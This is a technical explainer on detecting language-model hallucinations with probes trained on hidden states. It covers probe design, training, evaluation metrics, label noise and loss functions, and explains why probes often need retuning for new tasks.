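# Hallucination Detection with Probes on Hidden States, and Why the Probes Need Tuning for Each Task

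## What is a hallucination probe, and what might need tuning?

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how likely a piece of text is to be false or unsupported. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so a reader often cannot tell an invented date from a real one. The activations carry some information about the difference, and a probe can extract it with little compute. Probes do well on text that resembles their training data, but many do little better than guessing on a different kind of text until someone tunes them.

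### Two kinds of hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers two different faults. One is factual hallucination, which is text that is false about the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a simple example, in which a leading open-source model was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong.

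An ungrounded hallucination is text that the supplied source does not support. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model used retrieved passages to answer a question about ultrasound scans. The source gave 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for pictures, but the model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks.

Being grounded in a source is different from being true. Niu and colleagues' annotators marked a statement as hallucinated if the source did not contain it, even if it might well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source is grounded but false.

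Papers use different terms for these faults. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "factuality" and "faithfulness" for roughly the two faults above. It also calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source cannot confirm. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, redefines extrinsic as inconsistent with the model's training data. The invented credit-card policy is extrinsic by the survey's definition, yet *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) lists all of RAGTruth as an intrinsic benchmark. The definition matters for a probe because training fits the probe to whatever the annotators marked.

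Hallucination remains common in some of the strongest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November 2026 at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Because the rate excludes correct answers, a model with 70 correct answers out of 100 and a rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong ones. The rate varies widely between models, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models score only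 4%.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A span is a run of consecutive tokens that carries one label. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", a span whose last token, "02", may be the only wrong part.

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so the vector for the last word of an answer can carry information about the whole answer. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, write it as h with one index for the token's position and one for the layer.

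Even a small model produces many of these vectors. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) probes four models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. A 200-token answer from this model therefore produces 7,200 hidden states, or nearly 15 million numbers. Whoever builds a probe has to decide which hidden states to use.

### The linear probe

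The standard design is the linear probe, which turns one hidden state into one probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The term w·h is the sum of each entry of h multiplied by its matching weight. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. For hidden states of length 2,048, the probe has 2,049 numbers. Training sets these numbers from labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

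Suppose that hidden states have only three entries and that training produced w = (1.0, 0.4, 0.9) and b = −1.0. If the token "02" has the hidden state (0.8, −1.5, 2.0), the weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.0. Adding the bias gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 is a probability of about 0.73, so the probe flags the year as suspicious. If the token "born" has the hidden state (0.5, 1.0, −1.0), the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0. Adding the bias gives −1.0, and the probability is about 0.27, so the probe classifies the verb as probably fine.

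The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along it. This probe could fail on another task, for example, if wrong answers there differed from right ones mainly in the second entry. It would detect little of the difference, because its weight on that entry is only 0.4.

Researchers apply the formula to different hidden states. Obeso and colleagues compute a probability for every token and score a name or date by the highest probability among its tokens. Mrykhin and Malykh use the hidden state at a single position, while Rathmayr and colleagues average the hidden states over all the tokens of a response to produce one score. The hidden states can come from the generator, the model that wrote the text, or from an observer, a different model that processes the finished text. Two common extensions are the MLP (multilayer perceptron)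 probe, which has one or more non-linear layers, and the LoRA probe, which keeps the linear formula but also trains small low-rank changes to the language model's weights.

### How probing differs from other detectors

Most other detectors don't use hidden states. The simplest use the model's output probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how improbable its chosen tokens were. But a token can be improbable merely because there were many ways to phrase the same point, as Mrykhin and Malykh note. Sampling methods generate several answers to one question and check whether they agree. The best known, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures the spread across the groups. It takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one answer, according to figures cited by Rathmayr and colleagues,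 and it misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. A third approach splits the text into claims and searches for evidence on each. This is thorough but slow, because one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches, as Obeso and colleagues point out. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe takes less than half a millisecond once the hidden states have been computed, but probing first requires access to some model's internals and a supply of labelled examples. Entropy has no weights that could overfit one dataset, although a user still has to choose a threshold for flagging hallucinations.

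### How to score a probe

Take ten answers that a probe has scored, four of them hallucinated:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The base rate is the share of items that are hallucinated, here 40%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC in some papers) is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores above a randomly chosen correct one. Four hallucinated and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The hallucinated answers at 0.95 and 0.85 each score above all six correct ones, the one at 0.60 scores above five, and the one at 0.30 scores above three. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect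 ranking gives 1.0.

Recall at 10% false positives is the share of hallucinations the probe catches when it wrongly flags one in ten correct answers. With only six correct answers, a single false positive is already 17%, so the cut-off must be above 0.70 to stay within the limit. The probe then catches two of the four hallucinations, a recall of 50%. A real test set has enough correct answers to hit 10% almost exactly. This probe has a respectable AUROC but misses half the hallucinations at a tolerable false positive rate, so both numbers are worth checking.

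AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of hallucination, or where to put the cut-off. It also stays the same if correct answers become more common but keep the same distribution of scores, even though a larger share of the flags would then be false alarms.

### The datasets

Nine datasets recur in research on these probes:

- **TriviaQA:** trivia questions with short factual answers.
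- **LongFact:** 2,280 prompts that ask for long, detailed factual answers, which Obeso and colleagues extended with a much larger set called LongFact++.
- **HealthBench:** 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, with grading rubrics written by physicians.
- **MATH:** competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other areas.
- **GSM8K:** school-level word problems that need several steps and end in a number.
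- **MedQA:** multiple-choice medical questions.
- **SQuAD:** questions about Wikipedia passages, with reference answers written by people.
- **RAGTruth:** 17,790 responses by six models, covering question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses from structured data, in which annotators marked the unsupported spans.
- **HaluEval:** question answering, dialogue and summaries, including hallucinations produced on purpose.

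The datasets differ in their subjects and labelling rules. A TriviaQA answer is labelled right or wrong as a whole, while every name and date in a LongFact answer can have its own label. In RAGTruth, a true sentence can count as a hallucination. A probe's task is defined by the kind of text, the kind of question and the labelling rule, and changing any of these can create a new task.

### Three things that may need redoing

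"Tuning a probe for a new task" can mean three different jobs, with very different costs.

**Resetting the threshold**, the score above which a system flags text, takes the least work. Suppose every score in the table came out half as large on a new task. The order would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 would now flag nothing. Lowering it to 0.25 would restore the original flags. Only the threshold needs to change in this case, and a modest labelled sample is enough to find a better one.

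In practice, the threshold may be only part of the problem. Rathmayr and colleagues tested a probe at a threshold of 0.5 and measured F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are right. F1 was 0.76 over the whole RAGTruth test set, where the base rate was 35%, but about 0.40 on the answers of two generators with base rates near 10%. The threshold doesn't explain the whole difference, because ranking was also worse on those two generators (AUROC of 0.81 and 0.82, against 0.89 overall) and F1 tends to fall when hallucinations are rare. Still, the researchers say that anyone whose base rate differs from RAGTruth's must set a new threshold.

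**Refitting the weights** means collecting labelled examples from the new task, running them through the model to get the hidden states, and recomputing w and b with all other settings unchanged. The computation takes little time, and Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes per observer for 15,090 responses. Labelling is more expensive. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had two annotators label every response independently, at $25 an hour each, and added a third review when the two differed considerably. Changing the layer or model also requires a refit, even if the task stays the same, because the 700th entry of one model's hidden state has no fixed relation to the 700th entry of another's.

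**Choosing the hyperparameters again** is the most laborious kind of tuning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before fitting the probe's weights. The main ones are the layer and token position that supply the hidden state, and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from memorising its training examples. Another is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. To compare settings, a researcher has to fit a probe with each one and test all the probes on labelled examples kept out of training.

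Settings tuned on a different dataset can by themselves make a detector less accurate. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They tested ReDeEP, an unsupervised detector that scores a model's attention and other internal quantities. ReDeEP is not a linear probe, but it depends on settings tuned for each dataset, so it shows the effect of the settings without the added effect of refitting probe weights. On Dolly, another dataset of answers based on supplied text, ReDeEP reached an AUROC of 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50, no better than chance, with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using the Dolly settings lowered the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72. These results are for one detector on one model, and its score on Dolly was low even with settings tuned on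 Dolly.

AUROC on the new task roughly indicates what needs tuning. If AUROC is high but the probe's flags are inaccurate, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC is near 0.5, no threshold will help, and the weights or hyperparameters have to change, though sometimes even that fails. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted a linear probe for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, on MedQA itself and picked the best layer using held-out MedQA questions, but its AUROC was only 0.51.

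## How is a probe trained, and how well does it work on familiar text?

To train a hallucination probe, researchers collect text from a language model, label the parts that are wrong, and train a classifier to predict those labels from the model's hidden states. Probes trained this way do well on new text of the same kind. On long factual answers, the best ones catch about 70% of the invented names, dates and other details while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones.

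### SAPLMA, an early truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier called SAPLMA ("Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations") to predict whether short statements were true. Their dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a true fact from a table, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and made a false version by swapping in the value from another row.

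Azaria and Mitchell ran each statement through a language model, recorded the hidden state for the final word, and trained a small MLP on it. A probe could do well on a single topic by learning which words tend to go together there, so they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Guessing would give about 50%. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The probe on Llama 2 was right on 92% of statements about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. They guessed that the models had seen more text about cities.

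These results show that the hidden states carry information about truth that generalizes across topics, but not that the model uses this information when it writes, although the paper's title implies that it does.

SAPLMA did worse on statements that OPT had written. Three people checked 245 of these, and just under half were true. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and the probe classified about 70% of the statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to choose a stricter threshold, which raised accuracy at the best layer to 71% on the rest. So this early probe needed a new threshold when the text changed from templates to a model's own sentences.

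Researchers still use SAPLMA. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple-choice questions by joining each option to the question, probing the final token, and choosing the option with the highest probability of being true.

### Training a probe step by step

The first step is to generate answers that contain mistakes. If a model gets nearly everything right or refuses to answer, the probe has few hallucinations to learn from. Some datasets, such as HaluEval, are built by telling a model to hallucinate. The labels then take almost no work to produce, but these deliberate mistakes are unusually easy to detect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66–69% on two benchmarks of natural mistakes, RAGTruth and the paper's own TRIVIA+.

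That difference casts doubt on some very high probe scores. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval's question answering. But a much cruder signal, how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, reached 0.87 to 0.94 at the first layer. The model has done little processing by then, so this signal probably reflects the style of the answers more than their truth. The probes scored lower, at 0.90 to 0.93, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

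The second step is labelling. A program can label a short answer by counting the words it shares with a reference answer, but this is unreliable. "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" have no words in common, while an answer with the wrong date can differ from the right one by a single word. *CHORD* (2026), a detection method, therefore uses a language model to sort answers into correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions. *CHORD* then groups the abstentions with the correct answers, so "I don't know" counts as free of hallucination. Long answers are harder to label because they can mix true and false details, so each part needs its own label.

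Third, the researcher runs the finished text through the model once and saves the hidden states. Fourth, the researcher chooses a token position and a layer. SAPLMA uses the last token of a statement. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) applied probes to each token as the model generated it, in summaries, dialogue and descriptions of data. Some researchers fix the layer in advance, and others try many. *LUMOS*, for example, trains a probe on every candidate layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out examples.

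The fifth step is to fit the classifier, which means adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. A common method makes a small correction after each example, or after each batch:

new w = w + η(y − p)h

new b = b + η(y − p)

Here y is the label (1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct), p is the probe's current probability, h is the hidden state, and η is a small step size. In the worked example of a linear probe, the token "02" had the hidden state (0.8, −1.5, 2.0) and a probability of 0.73. If its label is "hallucinated", y − p is 0.27. With η = 0.1, the weights move from (1.0, 0.4, 0.9) to about (1.02, 0.36, 0.95), and the bias moves from −1.0 to −0.97. The token's probability rises to 0.77. A label of "correct" would move the weights in the opposite direction. Over thousands of examples, the weights settle on a direction that separates hallucinated from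 correct text as well as the data allow. This correction rule comes from the standard loss, binary cross-entropy, and another loss would give different corrections.

The last step is to score new text with the probe, using the same layer and token position as in training. For a fair test, the new text must come from questions that weren't in the training data. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the question.

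### Labelling names and dates in long answers

Obeso and colleagues applied this procedure to answers that run to several paragraphs. The LongFact prompts were too few for this and often led to vague answers. The larger set, LongFact++, has four kinds of prompt:

- about 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA
- 500 requests for biographies of notable people
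- about 1,000 research questions that ask for references
- 500 questions about landmark US court cases

They kept to well-known court cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones. In each prompt, they asked the model for as many specific details as possible.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, then labelled the answers with the help of web search. It picked out entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be right in context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery would be an error. Obeso and colleagues counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be counted too if Claude couldn't confirm it.

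Half of the marked spans were five tokens or shorter. Longer spans often came from false claims about how real things were related. For example, "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution but may be false about the person. In such cases, Claude tended to mark the whole phrase.

Claude sometimes hallucinated too, and marked text that wasn't in the answer. The researchers discarded any span that they couldn't match exactly to the original answer, but this check can't catch a wrong label on a real span. They audited the labels in two other ways:

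- **Human check:** a person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen spans and agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them.
- **Planted errors:** a language model rephrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors. Claude found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities that nobody had changed.

Claude missed some planted errors because it marked no span for them, but it gave the right label to every one it marked. Obeso and colleagues caution that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than a model's own inventions, so the labels on real answers may be less accurate.

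Each of the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, had a linear probe and a LoRA probe. The training data was about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. Most were long answers, and the rest were short answers to TriviaQA questions. The probes used hidden states from the layer 95% of the way through the model, and the training loss gave extra weight to tokens inside marked spans.

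### Results on the same kind of text

Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on new prompts from the datasets used in training. The table gives AUROC for the two probes and for two measures of the model's uncertainty:

| Test set and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| LongFact, 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
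| LongFact++, 70B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LongFact++, 8B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA, 70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

On long answers, even the linear probe far outperformed both measures. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact with the 70B model, semantic entropy caught 39% of the hallucinated entities, the linear probe 65% and the LoRA probe 72%. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, the LoRA probe would flag about 14 of the 20, along with 8 of the 80 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use.

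These figures cover only the entities that Claude marked. If Claude missed an invented date, the test didn't count it, whether or not the probe flagged it, so the true share of errors caught could be higher or lower than 72%.

Probes for three other models, from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, gave similar results with only 2,000 training responses per model. Linear probes reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact, and LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did about equally well on different kinds of entity, such as people, dates and organisations.

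A simple baseline, token entropy, beat the linear probe in one case. On TriviaQA with the 8B model, entropy had an AUROC of 0.938 against the probe's 0.918, and at a 10% false positive rate it caught 86% of wrong answers against the probe's 76%. A trivia answer is often a single name that can be written in only a few ways, so uncertainty about the next token probably reflects uncertainty about the fact. The choice of questions may also have helped. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the borderline cases. Entropy did much worse with the 70B model, so it isn't a dependable substitute for a probe even on short answers. But it needs no training, so it is worth checking that a probe built for short answers beats it.

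Entropy is a weaker signal in long text. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested entropy and token probability on Llama-3-8B's answers to 200 LongFact prompts, and neither predicted whether a claim was true better than guessing. Entropy's result here is worse than the 0.74 in the table, perhaps because a claim has more words than a name or date and so can be phrased in more ways.

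Asking the model directly also works less well on long text. Obeso and colleagues showed each model a sentence from its own answer and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

The LoRA probe was the most accurate detector in every row of the table, but it changes the model that writes the text. Without a safeguard, training it on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Obeso and colleagues fixed this by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities. The MMLU score rose to 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

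### Probing one claim at a time

A probe can also score whole claims. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split each long answer into short claims that made sense on their own, for example by replacing pronouns with the names they referred to. They ran each claim through a language model separately and applied a probe to one of the model's hidden states.

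Automatic fact-checkers labelled the claims by searching Wikipedia or the web. Checking LongFact claims cost about $6.60 per thousand. At that rate, labelling the largest training set, which had 4,469 claims, would have cost about $30. The human labelling for RAGTruth was far more expensive.

Han and colleagues compared probes on the first, second-last and last tokens of each claim. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on held-out training data was 0.55 for the first token, 0.77 for the second-last and 0.80 for the last. The first token does badly because its hidden state contains nothing about the rest of the claim. They also compared a linear probe with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can capture non-linear patterns. XGBoost was only marginally better.

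For the main test, they trained probes on LongFact claims and tested them on claims from biographies of 30 people. This is a less familiar kind of text than Obeso and colleagues used for their LongFact results. The probes had these AUROCs:

| Model | Training claims | AUROC on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,531 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,374 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,204 | 0.745 |
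| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,469 | 0.758 |

Han and colleagues conclude that detection improves steadily with model size, but the gain is only 0.03 for a model more than 100 times as large. The larger models also had more training claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those extra claims from the effect of size.

The scores are well below the 0.85 to 0.93 that Obeso and colleagues reported on long answers, but the two studies are hard to compare. Han and colleagues scored claims instead of entities, had much less training data, and tested on a different kind of text. The change of text explains only part of the gap. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out LongFact claims and 0.75 on the biographies. Even the 0.80 may be too high, because Han and colleagues pooled claims from all topics before splitting them, so claims from the same answer could end up in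 both the training and the held-out data.

The main advantage of these probes is that they need little compute. They beat semantic entropy even when it used five sampled answers and more than ten times as much compute. They roughly matched the best sampling methods, which compare claims across many answers, with as little as one-hundredth of the compute. But unlike token-level probes, they can't flag an error as the model writes it, because a second model must first split the answer into claims.

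Han and colleagues also describe the scores as well calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.7 should be right about 70% of the time. Their evidence is that accuracy rises as they discard the claims with the lowest scores. This shows that the scores rank claims usefully, but accuracy could rise in the same way even if every score were far too high.

### How wrong labels limit the measured score

A perfect probe would still get an imperfect score if some of the test labels were wrong. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out the size of the effect:

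measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β) / 2

Here α is the share of items labelled hallucinated that are actually correct, and β is the share of items labelled correct that are actually hallucinated. The formula assumes that the wrong labels fall at random within each group. A perfect probe has a true AUROC of 1, so it can score at most 1 − (α + β)/2 against these labels.

The planted-error audit gives a rough estimate of the limit for Obeso and colleagues' test. Claude correctly labelled every planted error it marked, so β is about zero. The errors it missed have no span, so they are not in the test. The remaining labelling mistakes are the 15.8% of correct entities that Claude wrongly flagged.

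Suppose the test has 100 hallucinated and 100 correct entities. Claude would label all 100 hallucinated entities and about 16 of the correct ones as hallucinated, a total of 116. A perfect probe would rank the 100 real hallucinations above the remaining 84 correct entities. It would rank the 16 mislabelled entities above those 84 only half the time, because both groups are correct. With α = 16/116, or about 0.14, the highest possible measured AUROC is 0.93. A LoRA probe that measured 0.90 on this test would have a true AUROC of about 0.97.

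The limit also depends on the base rate. If 60 of the 200 entities were hallucinated and 140 were correct, Claude would wrongly flag about 22 of the correct ones. Then α would be 22/82, or about 0.27, and a perfect probe could score only 0.87. But the LoRA probe for the 70B model scored 0.93 on LongFact++. Either more than 30% of the entities were hallucinated, or Claude made fewer mistakes on real answers than in the audit, or its mistakes weren't random.

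If Claude's labelling mistakes weren't random, a probe's test score could overstate its accuracy. For example, Claude may tend to flag true but obscure details because it can't find them on the web. A probe trained on Claude's labels could learn to flag obscure details too. Because Claude also labelled the test set, those flags would count as correct.

Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 test answers, and AUROC rose by about 0.01 for both probes they tested. This suggests that the choice of annotator matters little, although two Claude models may well make the same mistakes. The human check is also inconclusive because it covered only 50 spans, so the 84% agreement is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%.

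Random labeling errors in the training data do less damage than systematic ones. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking with the best AUROC on randomly corrupted labels is also the best on the true labels, although a probe needs more examples to find it. Systematic errors can teach a probe the wrong ranking, and more data with the same errors won't correct it. Chen and colleagues tested several hallucination detectors with both types of error and found that errors that depended on an example's content made detection significantly worse, while random errors did not.

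## Why does the training loss have to fit the task?

The training loss determines which of a probe's mistakes count most. The standard loss, binary cross-entropy, works well for a probe that gives one score to a whole answer, but less well for one that scores every token of a long text, because the many correct tokens outweigh the few hallucinated ones and a labelled span often includes words that aren't wrong. Researchers have designed other losses to deal with these problems but have tested few of the added terms separately.

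### Correct tokens outweigh hallucinated ones

For a single token, binary cross-entropy is

loss = −ln(q)

where q is the probability that the probe gives to the right label. For a hallucinated token, q is the probe's probability p, and for a correct token it is 1 − p. The loss is 0.105 when q is 0.9 and 1.609 when q is 0.2. Training adds up the losses of all the tokens.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, 10 of them hallucinated, and the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on each correct token and 0.2 on each hallucinated one. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses every hallucination. But the 990 correct tokens contribute 990 × 0.105, or about 104, to the loss, while the hallucinated tokens contribute 10 × 1.609, or about 16. So 87% of the loss comes from tokens that the probe already classifies correctly.

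During training, each token moves a linear probe's bias in proportion to y − p, the token's label minus its predicted probability of being hallucinated. The 10 hallucinated tokens raise the bias by 0.8 each, a total of 8, and the 990 correct tokens lower it by 0.1 each, a total of 99. The bias falls, which lowers the score of every token, including the hallucinated ones.

Real data can be nearly as imbalanced. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) tests its method on ReFact, a benchmark in which only 4% of tokens are labeled as hallucinated. Accuracy was 95–96%, about what a detector that flagged nothing would achieve, and the best F1 was only 0.35. The paper does not establish whether the imbalance or the method caused the poor results. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the tokens that begin a hallucinated span are even rarer, at 2.4%.

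AUROC doesn't reflect this imbalance. In the 1,000-token example, a false positive rate of 10% means 99 false flags, so even if a probe caught all 10 hallucinations, only 9% of its flags would be correct. *External Observers May See More Clearly* therefore relies mainly on PR-AUC, which averages the share of flags that are correct over different levels of recall. The paper's detector scored 0.362, compared with the 0.024 expected from random guessing.

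### Class weights and focal loss

Class weights multiply the loss of every hallucinated token by a fixed number, often the ratio of correct to hallucinated tokens, which is 99 in the example. Focal loss instead shrinks the loss of any token that the probe already gets right:

focal loss = −(1 − q)^γ × ln(q)

The exponent γ sets how strongly it does so. With γ = 2, a token with q = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy loss, while a token with q = 0.2 keeps 64%. Either method reverses the balance:

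| Loss | From 990 correct tokens | From 10 hallucinated tokens | Share from correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 104.3 | 16.1 | 87% |
| Cross-entropy with a class weight of 99 | 104.3 | 1,593 | 6% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.04 | 10.3 | 9% |

Focal loss has a drawback when some labels are wrong. Suppose an annotator mistakenly labeled a hallucinated token "correct", and the probe rightly gives it a hallucination probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, this token has 22 times the loss of an ordinary correct token in the example. Under focal loss, it has nearly 1,800 times the loss, because the token looks like a hard case. Long answers are hard to label completely, so this could matter in practice.

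Class weights have some of the same effect as a lower threshold. If a linear probe could model the true odds of hallucination exactly, class weights would change only its bias, which would raise all the scores but leave their order and the AUROC the same. Real probes only approximate the odds, so class weights can also change which direction the probe learns. In either case, the scores are no longer probabilities. With a weight of 99 on hallucinated tokens, a token with a 1% chance of being hallucinated would get a score of 0.5.

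One experiment tests whether a weighted loss improves the ranking of tokens or only shifts the threshold. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to score each token in solutions to maths problems. They trained it once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with a version that weighted each class by the other's share of the tokens. They compared F1 on flawed solutions while keeping the share of tokens left unflagged in flawless solutions at around 96% for both versions. The weighted loss gave a higher F1 on all four sets of maths problems. A linear probe on a frozen model may gain less, because it has far fewer parameters to adjust than the language model they fine-tuned.

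### When the label covers more than the error

Class weights and focal loss both assume that each token's label is right. That fails for a span such as "born in 2002", where only "02" may be wrong. Suppose the span has the label "hallucinated" and a probe gives its four tokens the following probabilities:

| Token | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hallucination | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
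| Cross-entropy loss | 1.31 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.31 |

The probe has found the error, but its total loss is 5.1, and 70% of that comes from "born" and "in". Training would therefore push the probe to flag these two words. They also appear in correct sentences, where training pushes the probe not to flag them.

A span-maximum term avoids this by applying cross-entropy only to the highest-scoring token in the span. Here that is "02", so the loss is just 0.31. If the date were right, the label would be "supported" and the loss would be −ln(1 − 0.73), or 1.31, which the probe could reduce only by lowering the highest score. The loss is therefore low for a hallucinated span when at least one token scores high, and for a supported span only when every token scores low.

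A longer span of correct text is more likely to contain a falsely high score. Suppose each token in a correct passage has a 2% chance of a falsely high score, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is then about 10% for 5 tokens, 23% for 13 tokens and 98% for 200 tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real increase would be smaller. In Obeso and colleagues' data, 90% of spans have 13 tokens or fewer. A threshold that suits these spans could produce many more false alarms if a system scored whole paragraphs by their highest token score.

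### How Obeso and colleagues combined the terms

Obeso and colleagues used a token-by-token term and a span-maximum term together:

probe loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted cross-entropy summed over all tokens) + ω × (span-maximum cross-entropy summed over all marked spans)

In the first term, tokens inside a marked span have weight 10 and all other tokens have weight 1. The tenfold weight applies to supported entities as well as hallucinated ones, unlike ordinary class weights. It is meant to stop easy background words, such as "the" and "was", from dominating the loss.

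Background words can also lead a probe to learn the wrong distinction. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 tokens are background, 90 belong to supported entities and 10 to hallucinated ones. A probe that can't distinguish between any of the tokens minimises its loss by giving each one a probability of 1%, for a total loss of 56. Now suppose that the probe learns to recognise names and dates but can't tell true ones from false ones. It gives background tokens a probability of zero and entity tokens 10%, and its loss falls by 42% to 32.5, even though it still can't detect hallucinations. With the tenfold weight on entity tokens, the same change reduces the loss by only 17%, so more of the possible reduction depends on learning which entities are false.

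The low weight on background text also limits the damage from missed labels. If Claude overlooked an error when labelling, that error has no marked span and counts as correct background text. Obeso and colleagues point out that the low weight keeps the loss from heavily penalising a probe that flags it.

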